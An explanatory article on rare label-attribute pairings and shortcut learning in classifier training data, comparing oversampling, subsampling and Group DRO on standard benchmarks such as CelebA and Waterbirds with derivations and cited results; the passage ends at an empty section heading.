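# Rare input-output pairings in training data, and oversampling as a remedy

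## What rare pairings are, and how training data is rebalanced

A rare pairing is a combination of two properties that appears far less often in training data than either property does alone. The usual example comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train image classifiers. Its training set has 162,770 faces, of which about 24,000 are blond and about 68,000 are men. Only 1,387 are blond men, compared with 22,880 blond women. If hair colour and gender were unrelated in the collection, there would be about 10,200 blond men.

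A classifier that learns to recognise blond hair from these faces tends to do well overall but badly on blond men. Similar failures occur outside the standard tests. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), describes pneumonia detectors that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays instead of signs of disease. The simplest remedy is to change how often each combination appears during training. This often raises accuracy on the rare combinations, though researchers disagree about why and about how reliable the gain is.

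### Groups, shortcuts and what an average can hide

Every training example has a label to predict (blond or not blond) and an attribute, which is some other property of the input (man or woman). A group is all the examples that share a label and an attribute value. CelebA has two labels and two attribute values, so it has four groups.

The core feature is the part of the input that determines the right answer wherever the model is used: the hair, in this case. A shortcut is an attribute that predicts the label in training but need not do so in use. Most papers call it a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal version, which splits the input $z$ into $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$ and requires that

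$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}.$$

In words, the spurious feature carries information about the label $y$ that the core feature lacks, and this extra information disappears once the model is in use. Training data alone therefore cannot show which features are shortcuts without some knowledge of the deployment. Read strictly, the definition excludes some of the clearest examples. A bird's anatomy is enough to identify its species, so the background adds no information for a viewer who reads the anatomy perfectly. The background helps a network because the network reads anatomy imperfectly. The looser definition covers both situations.

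Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data as it comes. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. With $n$ examples, $n_g$ of them in group $g$, and $L_g$ for the mean loss within that group, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g .$$

For blond men $n_g/n$ is 0.0085, so their loss makes up less than one part in a hundred of the weighting.

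Researchers usually measure the damage by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CelebA with ordinary training. The network classified 94.8% of test faces correctly, but only 41.1% of those in its worst group, blond men. The test set has 19,962 faces, including 180 blond men, so the network got 74 of them right and 106 wrong. Those 106 mistakes lower the average by only about half a percentage point. The same experiment gave 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group on bird photographs, and 82.5% and 65.7% on a language task.

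A lead of two or three points on CelebA is weak evidence that one method beats another. The worst group has only 180 test faces, so the result for a single blond man changes accuracy by more than half a point. In a second set of runs, Sagawa and colleagues put the standard deviation of their worst-group figure for ordinary training at 3.7 points. Ordinary training's accuracy also depends heavily on tuning. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of training settings. With the settings and stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data, ordinary training reached 79.7% on CelebA's worst group. The 41.1% figure comes from a network trained to convergence on default settings, which is common practice but far from the best that ordinary training can do.

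### The four standard datasets

Most of the experimental literature uses four datasets. The training counts below are from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | Label | Training examples, by attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond | 22,880 women; 1,387 men |
| CelebA | not blond | 71,629 women; 66,874 men |
| Waterbirds | landbird | 3,498 on land; 184 on water |
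| Waterbirds | waterbird | 56 on land; 1,057 on water |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | 57,498 without negation; 11,158 with |
| MultiNLI | entailment | 67,376 without negation; 1,521 with |
| MultiNLI | neutral | 66,630 without negation; 1,992 with |
| CivilComments | non-toxic | 148,186 without identity terms; 90,337 with |
| CivilComments | toxic | 12,731 without identity terms; 17,784 with |

Waterbirds is artificial. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto scenery from another: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. They put 95% of each kind of bird on its matching background in training. In the validation and test sets they split each kind evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. (Idrissi and colleagues print the same four training counts with land and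 water exchanged throughout. The original paper confirms that the group of 56 is waterbirds on land.)

In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Crowdworkers used these words in many of the contradictions they wrote, so 76% of the training pairs that contain one are contradictions. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions any gender, LGBT, racial or religious identity. A second version of CivilComments keeps the eight identity categories separate, and results on the two versions are not directly comparable.

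The counts show that these are quite different problems. On Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background gets 95% of the training set right and every example in the two rare groups wrong. On CelebA, gender alone does not improve average accuracy. Most women are not blond either, so the best rule that uses only gender is to always predict "not blond", which is right 85% of the time. Gender becomes useful when combined with the hair, because being male makes it less likely that a person's light hair is blond. On MultiNLI, the negation words appear in only 7% of pairs, and a rule based on them alone is right 38% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing a single label.

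Another way to judge rarity is to compare each smallest group with the size it would have if label and attribute were independent. There are 56 waterbirds on land, when independence would give about 825. There are 1,521 entailments with negation, compared with an expected 4,900 or so. Toxic comments without identity terms are hardly rare by this measure, since there are 12,731 of them and independence would give about 18,250.

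Two studies of the benchmarks reach a similar judgement by other methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, classify Waterbirds and CelebA as cases of spurious correlation, MultiNLI as a shortage of one attribute value, and CivilComments as a shortage of both attribute values and labels. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, measured on a logarithmic scale how much better a group-weighted model explains the worst test group than an ordinarily trained model does. CelebA scored 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32, CivilComments 1.00 and MultiNLI −0.15. They also found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset. Success on one of these datasets therefore doesn't show that a remedy works on shortcuts in general, and MultiNLI is doubtful evidence about shortcuts at all.

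The 2019 figures come from networks that learned the shortcut from the dataset. *SpurLens* (2025) tested multimodal language models, which take both images and text, without training them on Waterbirds. It asked them whether each image contained a waterbird, and every model was less accurate when the background did not match the bird. The paper notes that part of this gap may arise because the pasted birds look odd.

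### Ways of rebalancing

Oversampling means drawing rare examples more often during training. Suppose an epoch, one nominal pass through the data, consists of as many draws as there are training examples, and the sampler picks each of the $m$ groups equally often. The expected number of draws for an example in group $g$ is then

$$\frac{n}{m\,n_g}.$$

For CelebA, $n$ is 162,770 and $m$ is 4, so each group receives about 40,693 draws per epoch. Each of the 1,387 images of blond men is therefore drawn about 29 times, compared with about 1.8 times for each image of a blond woman, 0.61 for a non-blond man and 0.57 for a non-blond woman. These are averages over random draws, and in any one epoch more than half of the images of non-blond women do not appear. Over 50 epochs, the length of Sagawa and colleagues' standard CelebA runs, the network would see the same 1,387 images of blond men nearly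 1,500 times each.

Upweighting keeps ordinary sampling but multiplies the loss on rare examples. If the multiplier is $n/(m\,n_g)$, the weights are the same 29 and 0.57, and the expected loss over an epoch is identical to that under oversampling, but individual training steps differ. An ordinary batch of 128 faces contains one blond man on average, and about a third of batches contain none, so upweighting produces occasional large updates. Oversampling puts about 32 blond men into every batch at normal weight.

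Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Researchers normally do this once, before training starts. Balancing CelebA's four groups this way keeps 5,548 faces, or 3.4% of the set. Balancing Waterbirds keeps 224 of 4,795 photographs.

Any of these techniques can equalise the labels only, which is class balancing, or every combination of label and attribute, which is group balancing. The practical difference is that group balancing requires someone to record the attribute of each training example. The statistical difference shows up in a decomposition that Yang and colleagues derive from Bayes' theorem:

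$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core feature, the second is the contribution of the attribute $a$, and the third is the label's base rate. In CelebA, the base rate of blond hair is 14.9%. Men make up 5.7% of blond people and 41.9% of everyone, so the attribute factor for a man is 0.057/0.419, or about 0.14. Ignoring the core feature, this lowers the probability that he is blond from 14.9% to 2.0%.

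Class balancing corrects only the last factor. It raises the base rate of blond hair to 50%, but men remain 5.7% of the blond faces. Gender then becomes a better guide than before. The rule "women are blond, men are not" is right 71% of the time on class-balanced data, where a constant guess is right 50% of the time. Group balancing lowers the rule's accuracy to 50% as well. Class balancing can also leave a rare pairing as rare as before, or make it rarer. MultiNLI's three labels are already almost equally common, so balancing them changes little, although the smallest group is 0.7% of the data. On Waterbirds, subsampling by class cuts the landbirds to less than a third, which reduces the 184 landbirds on water to about 56.

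Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts each group's weight during training instead of keeping it fixed. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm raises a group's weight while its loss is high and trains on the weighted loss, which in effect minimises the highest group loss, $\max_g L_g$, instead of the average. A small group that the model already fits well gets little extra weight, whereas oversampling keeps repeating its examples regardless.

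Papers use these names inconsistently, as LaBonte and colleagues warn. They use "upsampling" for changing how often examples are drawn, "upweighting" for changing how much each example's loss counts, and "subsetting" for discarding data. Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" for changing how often examples are drawn. Sagawa and colleagues report results for "upweighting", but they used a sampler that draws from each group with equal probability, which is oversampling. A reader who compares results across papers therefore has to check which procedure each one used.

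### From rare classes to rare pairings

Engineers first devised these techniques for rare classes, such as fraudulent phone calls or oil slicks in radar images. One oil-slick project had 42 slicks and 2,471 look-alikes, and trained on 100 draws from each group. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of mammograms in which 98% of pixels are normal, so a program that always answers "normal" is 98% accurate but useless. The paper argues that plain copying makes a decision tree draw small, specific regions around the repeated points. Its alternative, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, takes a rare example $x_i$, picks one of its nearest neighbours $x_j$ in the same class, and creates a new example at a random point on the line between them: $x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda(x_j - x_i)$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen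 and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works had cited the paper by November 2026. Its assessment, which covers only tabular data, is that in independent studies the gains shrink when the comparison uses a strong learner and a tuned decision threshold, and that resampling makes the predicted probabilities less reliable.

A rare pairing differs from a rare class in that both of its parts may be common. If a classifier misses a rare class, an engineer can simply lower the score at which it answers "yes", but this is not a good remedy for a rare pairing. Lowering the score for "blond" would catch more blond men but also mislabel more dark-haired women as blond, and the classifier would still treat the same hair differently on men and women.

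The two problems are still connected, because scarcity can create shortcuts by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a feature that takes one of two values at random, independently of the class. The probability that it has the same value in all $n$ examples of a rare class is $2^{1-n}$. For ten examples that is one in 512, but a photograph has so many features that some may match by chance. Examples of the common class can expose such a coincidence by showing the same value without the rare label. Subsampling discards some of that evidence, while oversampling keeps it but adds no new rare examples to break the coincidence.

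## The view that skewed data is the cause and balancing is the cure

One explanation of these failures is that they come entirely from the data. In CelebA's training set, 98% of the men are not blond. Being a man is therefore real evidence against having blond hair, and a classifier that uses this evidence has learned a pattern that is present in its examples. It would learn the same pattern with a better optimiser, a bigger network or ten times as many photographs from the same source. If that is right, the remedy is to change the proportions in the data until the attribute carries no information about the label.

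### Why a perfect learner would still fail

The case for this view is strongest for a learner that learns its training distribution perfectly. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) derive what such a learner predicts in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They use the result for a method that corrects language models after training, but the result applies to any classifier with two labels.

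Let $y=1$ mean blond, let $c$ be the core content (the hair) and let $s$ be the value of the shortcut (man or woman). The derivation assumes that $c$ and $s$ are independent given the label. Among blond people, in other words, men's hair looks like women's hair, and the same goes for everyone else. Bayes' rule gives the odds of blond for a particular face:

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid c,s)}{P(y=0\mid c,s)}=\frac{P(c,s\mid y=1)}{P(c,s\mid y=0)}\cdot\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} .$$

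By the independence assumption, $P(c,s\mid y)$ splits into $P(c\mid y)\,P(s\mid y)$. The factors in $c$ combine with the base rate to give the odds from the hair alone, which leaves

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid c,s)}{P(y=0\mid c,s)}=\frac{P(y=1\mid c)}{P(y=0\mid c)}\cdot\frac{P(s\mid y=1)}{P(s\mid y=0)} .$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With $\operatorname{logit} p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds,

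$$\operatorname{logit}P(y=1\mid c,s)=\operatorname{logit}P(y=1\mid c)+\lambda(s),\qquad \lambda(s)=\log\frac{P(s\mid y=1)}{P(s\mid y=0)} .$$

So the perfect learner predicts from the hair alone, then shifts that prediction by an amount that depends only on the shortcut.

In CelebA, men make up 5.7% of blond people and 48.3% of the rest, so $\lambda$ for men is $\log(0.057/0.483)$, or about −2.14. Women make up 94.3% and 51.7%, which gives +0.60. Suppose a face's hair alone implies an 80% chance of blond, which is a log-odds of 1.39. If the face is a man's, adding $\lambda$ lowers the log-odds to −0.75, a probability of 32%, and the classifier predicts "not blond". If it is a woman's, the log-odds rises to 1.99, or 88%. The classifier therefore calls a man blond only when his hair alone implies a chance of at least 89%, while the threshold for a woman is 35%. A classifier that used the same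 threshold for both would do worse on average on data like CelebA's training set.

The shortcut term probably doesn't explain all the errors on blond men made by the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence, which got 59% of them wrong. The term is a constant shift, so it matters only where the core evidence leaves some doubt. Here it can cause errors only on blond men whose hair implies less than an 89% probability of the blond label. For it alone to explain the 59%, more than half of CelebA's blond men would need hair that ambiguous, which seems like a lot even allowing for careless labels. The error rate of about 20% that Idrissi and colleagues got from well-tuned ordinary training fits the formula better.

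The independence assumption is also doubtful for faces. Men tend to wear their hair shorter, so a photograph of a blond man shows less hair, and knowing the person's sex would still help a model interpret the visible hair even in balanced data. The derivation also requires every shortcut value to occur with both labels. If a collection had no blond men, $\lambda$ would be minus infinity, and no reweighting of the existing photographs could change it.

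### What balancing does to the shortcut term

The term $\lambda(s)$ is zero when each attribute value is equally common under both labels. Group balancing achieves this by sampling so that men make up half of the blond examples and half of the non-blond ones.

Group balancing does more than the formula requires. Sex and hair colour can be made independent without changing CelebA's overall shares of men (41.9%) and blond people (14.9%). This takes a weight of $P(s)/P(s\mid y)$ on each group, where $s$ is sex and $y$ is hair colour: 7.3 for blond men, 0.62 for blond women, 0.87 for non-blond men and 1.12 for non-blond women. Group balancing gives blond men a weight of 29. The extra factor of four equalises the labels and the sexes, which has nothing to do with the shortcut.

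Equalising the labels has a large effect of its own. It raises the base rate of blond from 14.9% to 50%, which adds 1.74 to the log-odds of blond for men and women alike. Hair that implied an 80% probability of blond before group balancing implies 96% afterwards.

Class balancing adds the same 1.74 but leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. The classifier then gives the man in the example a 73% probability of being blond, which is above the threshold, and gives a woman with the same hair 98%. Class balancing can therefore correct the predictions for many blond men without weakening the shortcut, by making the classifier more likely to answer "blond". So a gain in worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a model has stopped using the shortcut.

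### Evidence that the skew is the cause

Matton and colleagues tested six open-weight language models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was a closing sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the other, the model used biographies to distinguish attorneys from paralegals, and the shortcut was gender. The fine-tuning data had a 95% skew, which makes the shortcut term −2.94 or +2.94, and the test data reversed the association.

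AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Models fine-tuned on the skewed data, with the loss computed only on the label, had an AUROC of 0.077 on maths and 0.378 on biographies. The same models fine-tuned on balanced data scored 0.791 and 0.945.

The formula fits the maths result closely. In about 90% of test pairs, the shortcut lowers the correct solution's score by 2.94 and raises the incorrect one's by the same amount. If the mathematics never outweighs that gap of 5.9, the model can rank correctly only among the remaining pairs, and the expected AUROC is about 0.078. For the biographies, the same arithmetic implies that the content outweighs the gap in roughly a third of the pairs where the shortcut works against the correct ranking. These figures are averages over six models, so the close agreement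 on maths may be partly luck, but it is hard to see why a model that failed for an unrelated reason would score so close to the predicted value.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more gradual test in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, using text classifiers trained on documents from two sources, such as two hospitals. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other. They measured worst-group accuracy on a series of test sets that ranged from the same skew to the opposite skew. They kept the overall share of each label and each source at one half throughout, so only the pairing of label and source changed. Accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the test sets moved away from the training skew, with $R^2$ values (the share of variation that the line explains) of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on three datasets. Ordinary training never reached satisfactory accuracy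 on the reversed data, even when the researchers used the test results to choose when to stop.

Both experiments support skew as a cause. They provide less evidence that oversampling is a cure, and Matton and colleagues in particular balanced their data with new examples of the rare pairing rather than repeated ones. For the maths task, they reassigned the opinion sentences. For the biographies, they had too few male paralegals (173 in the original training split), so they used a language model to change the gender in other biographies.

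### How much balancing helps

Idrissi and colleagues made what is still the most thorough comparison of simple balancing with other methods. They ran seven procedures on the four standard datasets, fine-tuning ResNet-50 on the images and BERT, a pretrained language model, on the text. For each procedure and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and any settings specific to the procedure, running each combination five times. They chose among the combinations by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The table gives the worst-group accuracy on the test sets, in percent.

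| Procedure | Attribute labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class oversampling | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | no | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group oversampling | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
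| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

(Just Train Twice trains a model briefly and then repeats the examples it got wrong.)

Group balancing beat ordinary training on every dataset and did about as well as Group DRO on all but MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, Group DRO and group oversampling both averaged 81.3, and group subsampling averaged 82.2. Subsampling was also much faster, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch against 39 for ordinary training. Class subsampling did worst. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it can accidentally discard most of a rare group.

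The gains are modest, however. Group oversampling improved accuracy on CelebA's worst group by 4.6 points here, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had found an improvement of 35.5 points, from 47.8% to 83.3%. Oversampling reached almost the same accuracy in both studies, but ordinary training did much better here, so tuning could have produced much of the gain that seemed to come from balancing in 2019.

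The training counts also allow a comparison of the gains with what the log-odds formula would suggest. In the next table, the shortcut term is $\lambda$ for the rare pairing and the base-rate term is the log-odds of its label. The last two columns give the gain over ordinary training in points of worst-group accuracy.

| Rare pairing | Shortcut term | Base-rate term | Class oversampling | Group oversampling |
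|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | −2.94 | −1.20 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| CelebA: blond man | −2.13 | −1.74 | +3.2 | +4.6 |
| MultiNLI: entailment (against contradiction) with negation | −2.00 | 0.00 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| CivilComments: toxic, no identity terms | −0.40 | −2.06 | +6.2 | +10.7 |

Class oversampling helps more where the label is rarer, as expected. The gain from group oversampling is largest on CivilComments, where the shortcut is weakest, and small on Waterbirds, where it is strongest, so it does not follow the shortcut term. Class labels alone were enough to get more than half of the average gain from group oversampling (2.7 of 4.9 points). Four datasets with standard deviations of one to four points are limited evidence, but once ordinary training is carefully tuned, a large part of what balancing corrects on these benchmarks seems to be the scarcity of a label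 rather than of a pairing.

All of these results also depend on attribute labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, the scores dropped by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 13.1 for class oversampling, 17.2 for group oversampling, 10.4 for group subsampling and 14.9 for Group DRO. Group subsampling then had the highest average score, 68.4, which is still below the 73.5 that ordinary training gets with a labelled validation set. Someone with attribute labels for only a small part of the data would therefore do better to use them for choosing the model than for balancing.

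Even labels may not be enough when data are scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, retested Group DRO and other corrections on small, extremely skewed image datasets and kept the same skew in the validation sets. The validation sets held so few rare examples that choosing settings became unreliable. Results on Waterbirds don't reveal this problem because its validation set is evenly split.

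A more recent test produced the same basic ranking. Tan and colleagues measured average worst-group accuracy on their three multi-source datasets with the skew reversed, and found 0.57 for ordinary training, 0.64 for oversampling and 0.65 for subsampling. Fifteen more elaborate methods scored between 0.56 and 0.62, and the two best of them include balanced sampling. But balancing was not a complete cure there either, since it raised worst-group accuracy only from 0.37 to 0.47 on the task of predicting deaths from hospital notes. Tan and colleagues also point out that balancing becomes impractical when an attribute has hundreds of values, most of them rare, and that a continuous attribute such as pollution has no natural groups to balance.

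### Group DRO as balancing with adaptive weights

Group DRO begins from the same equal shares as group balancing and lets the losses adjust them. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Give each of the $m$ groups the same weight, $q_g = 1/m$.
2. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw one example from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta$ is a small step size. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
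4. Update the model on the example with an ordinary gradient step multiplied by $q_g$.
5. Return to step 2.

In practice, programs process examples in batches. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, describes the batch version, which computes the mean loss $\bar L_g$ of each group in the batch, multiplies each $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta \bar L_g)$, and takes a gradient step on $\sum_g q_g \bar L_g$. With $\eta=0$ the weights never change, and the sampling scheme above is group-balanced oversampling with a smaller learning rate. *Contextures* (2025) treats both methods as forms of generalised reweighting, in which the weights may be fixed or change during training.

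Suppose the mean loss is 2.0 on blond men and 0.2 on each of the other three groups, and $\eta$ is 0.1, the value Idrissi and colleagues used. After one batch, the weight on blond men rises from 25% to 28.5%. After ten batches with the same losses, it reaches 67%, and each of the other groups has 11%. The model now trains mostly on blond men, so their loss falls. If all four losses become equal, the multipliers cancel in the rescaling and the weights stay at 67% and 11%. They shift again only when some group's loss exceeds the others'. A weighted average is greatest when all the weight is on the worst group, so shifting weight towards high-loss groups while training the model to reduce the weighted loss amounts to minimising the highest group loss.

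Sagawa and colleagues change the group weights gradually because they found an earlier algorithm unstable. That algorithm jumped at each step to whichever group had the worst average loss. Their version takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

They also offer a correction for small groups, where accuracy tends to be much lower on new data than on the training examples. In one Waterbirds run, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before the comparison. With $C=2$, the best value in their Waterbirds runs, that adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the algorithm keeps prioritizing the small group after its training loss has fallen to the level of the others. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on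 Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Setting $C$ to 4 overcorrected and worsened performance on the large groups.

### The MultiNLI exception

Adaptive weights made a clear difference on one dataset, MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues measured 78.0% for Group DRO, 69.6% for group oversampling and 68.9% for group subsampling. Sagawa and colleagues had found a wider gap, with 77.7% for Group DRO and 64.8% for oversampling, which in their runs did slightly worse than ordinary training at 66.4%.

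The two teams explain this differently. Idrissi and colleagues point out that negation words appear in few of the pairs, so the shortcut is mild, but removing it completely means losing a lot of data. Group subsampling keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, and oversampling for two epochs has a similar but weaker effect. Sagawa and colleagues think oversampling overemphasises the rare group, so the model fits it extremely well at the expense of the others. Both accounts imply that giving the groups equal shares was wrong for this dataset.

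It is also possible that Group DRO's lead has little to do with shortcuts. Equal shares make the attribute uninformative, but some groups can still be harder than others. If neutral pairs are inherently harder to recognise than contradictions, Group DRO will raise worst-group accuracy even where no shortcut exists, because it keeps adding weight to the worst group. Bell and colleagues' measure showed almost no sign of shortcut reliance on MultiNLI, which is consistent with this explanation.

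In theory, adaptive weights can find solutions that no fixed weights could, but only when the loss is not convex. For convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), Sagawa and colleagues show that some fixed weighting always leads to the same model. For the losses of neural networks, they give a counterexample with two data points. A compromise model has a worst loss of 0.6, but under any fixed weighting, a model that fits one point well and has a loss of 1.0 on the other has a lower weighted loss.

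Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, reply that such cases hardly matter in practice. They prove that at any local optimum of the worst-group objective, the average loss on some mixture of the groups has zero gradient, so ordinary training on that mixture could in principle stop at the same model. The counterexample works because that model is a local maximum of the mixture's loss, not a minimum. They argue that large networks rarely meet such strong downward curvature, and that an algorithm like Group DRO would fail to settle at such a maximum anyway. They see "no substantial difference" between running such an algorithm and training on well-chosen proportions.

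If they are right, MultiNLI is evidence only against equal shares, not against balancing in general, and some fixed set of proportions would do about as well as Group DRO. This is of limited help to an engineer because, as Sagawa and colleagues note, finding those proportions means solving the same problem that Group DRO solves. The adaptive weights are also unreliable. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Group DRO averaged 0.57, no better than ordinary training and well below plain oversampling.

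Group DRO has a known weakness when one group is hard for reasons no training can fix, such as photographs from a bad camera. It concentrates on that group, gains little there and makes performance on the other groups worse, closer to that group's level. Słowik and Bottou recommend first training a separate model on each group to learn the best loss it can reach, then comparing groups by how far their loss is from that best. This check works for groups such as "all men", but it is uninformative for the groups in this literature, such as blond men, whose members all have the same label. A model trained only on blond men could answer "blond" every time and reach a loss of zero.

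### How far early-stopped oversampling resembles subsampling

Oversampling and subsampling aim at the same proportions, but long training affects them very differently. When Idrissi and colleagues repeated their model selection using only models with weak weight decay and no early stopping, group oversampling lost 12.0 points on average, Group DRO 10.3, ordinary training 9.4 and group subsampling 1.5. The advantage of group oversampling over ordinary training shrank from 4.9 points to 2.3. One proposed reason is that weighting examples stops having an effect once a network fits all its training data.

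Idrissi and colleagues add that oversampling, when it works, may be subsampling in disguise. Their sampler draws with replacement, so a short run never reaches some of the common examples. After $k$ draws from a group of $N$ examples, the expected number of different examples seen is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right).$$

They state that the best oversampling run on CelebA stopped after three epochs and had therefore trained on only 44% of the common examples. This doesn't match their formula, which gives 44% after one epoch and 83% after three, since each epoch makes about 81,400 draws from the 138,503 people who are not blond. According to their appendix, the best CelebA setting stopped after 6.2 epochs on average, by which point the formula gives 97%.

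Early-stopped oversampling resembles subsampling more closely on Waterbirds and MultiNLI than on CelebA. The best oversampling setting stopped after three epochs on Waterbirds, when the network had seen 64% of the landbirds on land, and after two on MultiNLI, when it had seen about 66% of the pairs without negation. Even these runs differ greatly from subsampling, which keeps only 1.6% of the landbirds on land. On CelebA, early-stopped oversampling uses nearly all of the common examples, and by epoch 6.2 it has drawn each blond man about 180 times. The best subsampling setting stopped after 8.2 epochs, when the network had seen each blond man about eight times.

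## The view that networks memorise rare examples, so repeating them fails

In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, long training hurt oversampling far more than subsampling. Both methods give the groups equal shares, so proportions alone cannot explain the difference. A second view is that memorisation causes it. A network memorises an example when it fits that example using details peculiar to it, such as one twig or one patch of glare, and learns nothing that applies to other inputs.

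This view's strongest claim is about tasks where the core feature always gives the right answer. A perfect learner would not need a shortcut on these tasks, but a large network can fit the data without learning the core feature. On Waterbirds, the background gives the right label for 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs, and the network can memorise the other 240. Its training loss is then close to zero, so further training does little to make it learn the birds' anatomy. Adding copies of the 240 photographs barely changes this, because the network already labels them correctly.

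### A toy model with room to memorise

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, built a model simple enough to analyse. The label $y$ and the attribute $a$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and they agree in most training examples. Each input has three parts:

$$x_{\text{core}}\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\mid a\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N}I_N\right).$$

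The first is the core feature and the second is the shortcut. The third is a noise vector, a list of $N$ random numbers that carry no information about the other two. When $N$ is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. A linear classifier can then memorise an example by adding a multiple of its noise vector to the weights, which raises the score on that example and hardly affects any other.

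Many sets of weights fit such data perfectly, and long training leads to the set with the smallest norm. Each memorised example adds to the norm, so training favours the rule that leaves the fewest exceptions. A classifier that uses only the shortcut has to memorise the $n_{\min}$ rare examples, and one that uses only the core feature has to memorise every example on which that feature is too noisy. For constants $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\gamma_3$, the paper proves that

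$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},\qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

The first cost grows with the number of rare examples and the second with the size of the whole training set.

The paper's simulations show the trade-off in a close relative of this model, using 3,000 training examples, 90% of them common. The noise in the core feature amounted to a standard deviation of 1, which put about 16% of examples, or 480, on the wrong side. The shortcut was almost noiseless and was wrong only on the 300 rare examples, so it left fewer exceptions. Even with upweighting, the largest models got about 55% of the worst group wrong, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the groups were equal in size, or noise replaced the shortcut, large models did better than small ones.

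The toy model doesn't establish the strongest claim, because its core feature is noisy. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the core feature is fully predictive but smaller in scale than the shortcut, so a network learns it more slowly. The shortcut was right for 90% of training examples. Without noise features, a network trained in the ordinary way relied on the shortcut at first, then shifted to the core feature to fit the exceptions, and it classified new rare examples correctly. With noise features, the network memorised the exceptions and never shifted to the core feature. In this setting, the shortcut did lasting harm only when the network also memorised the exceptions.

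### Network size and subsampling

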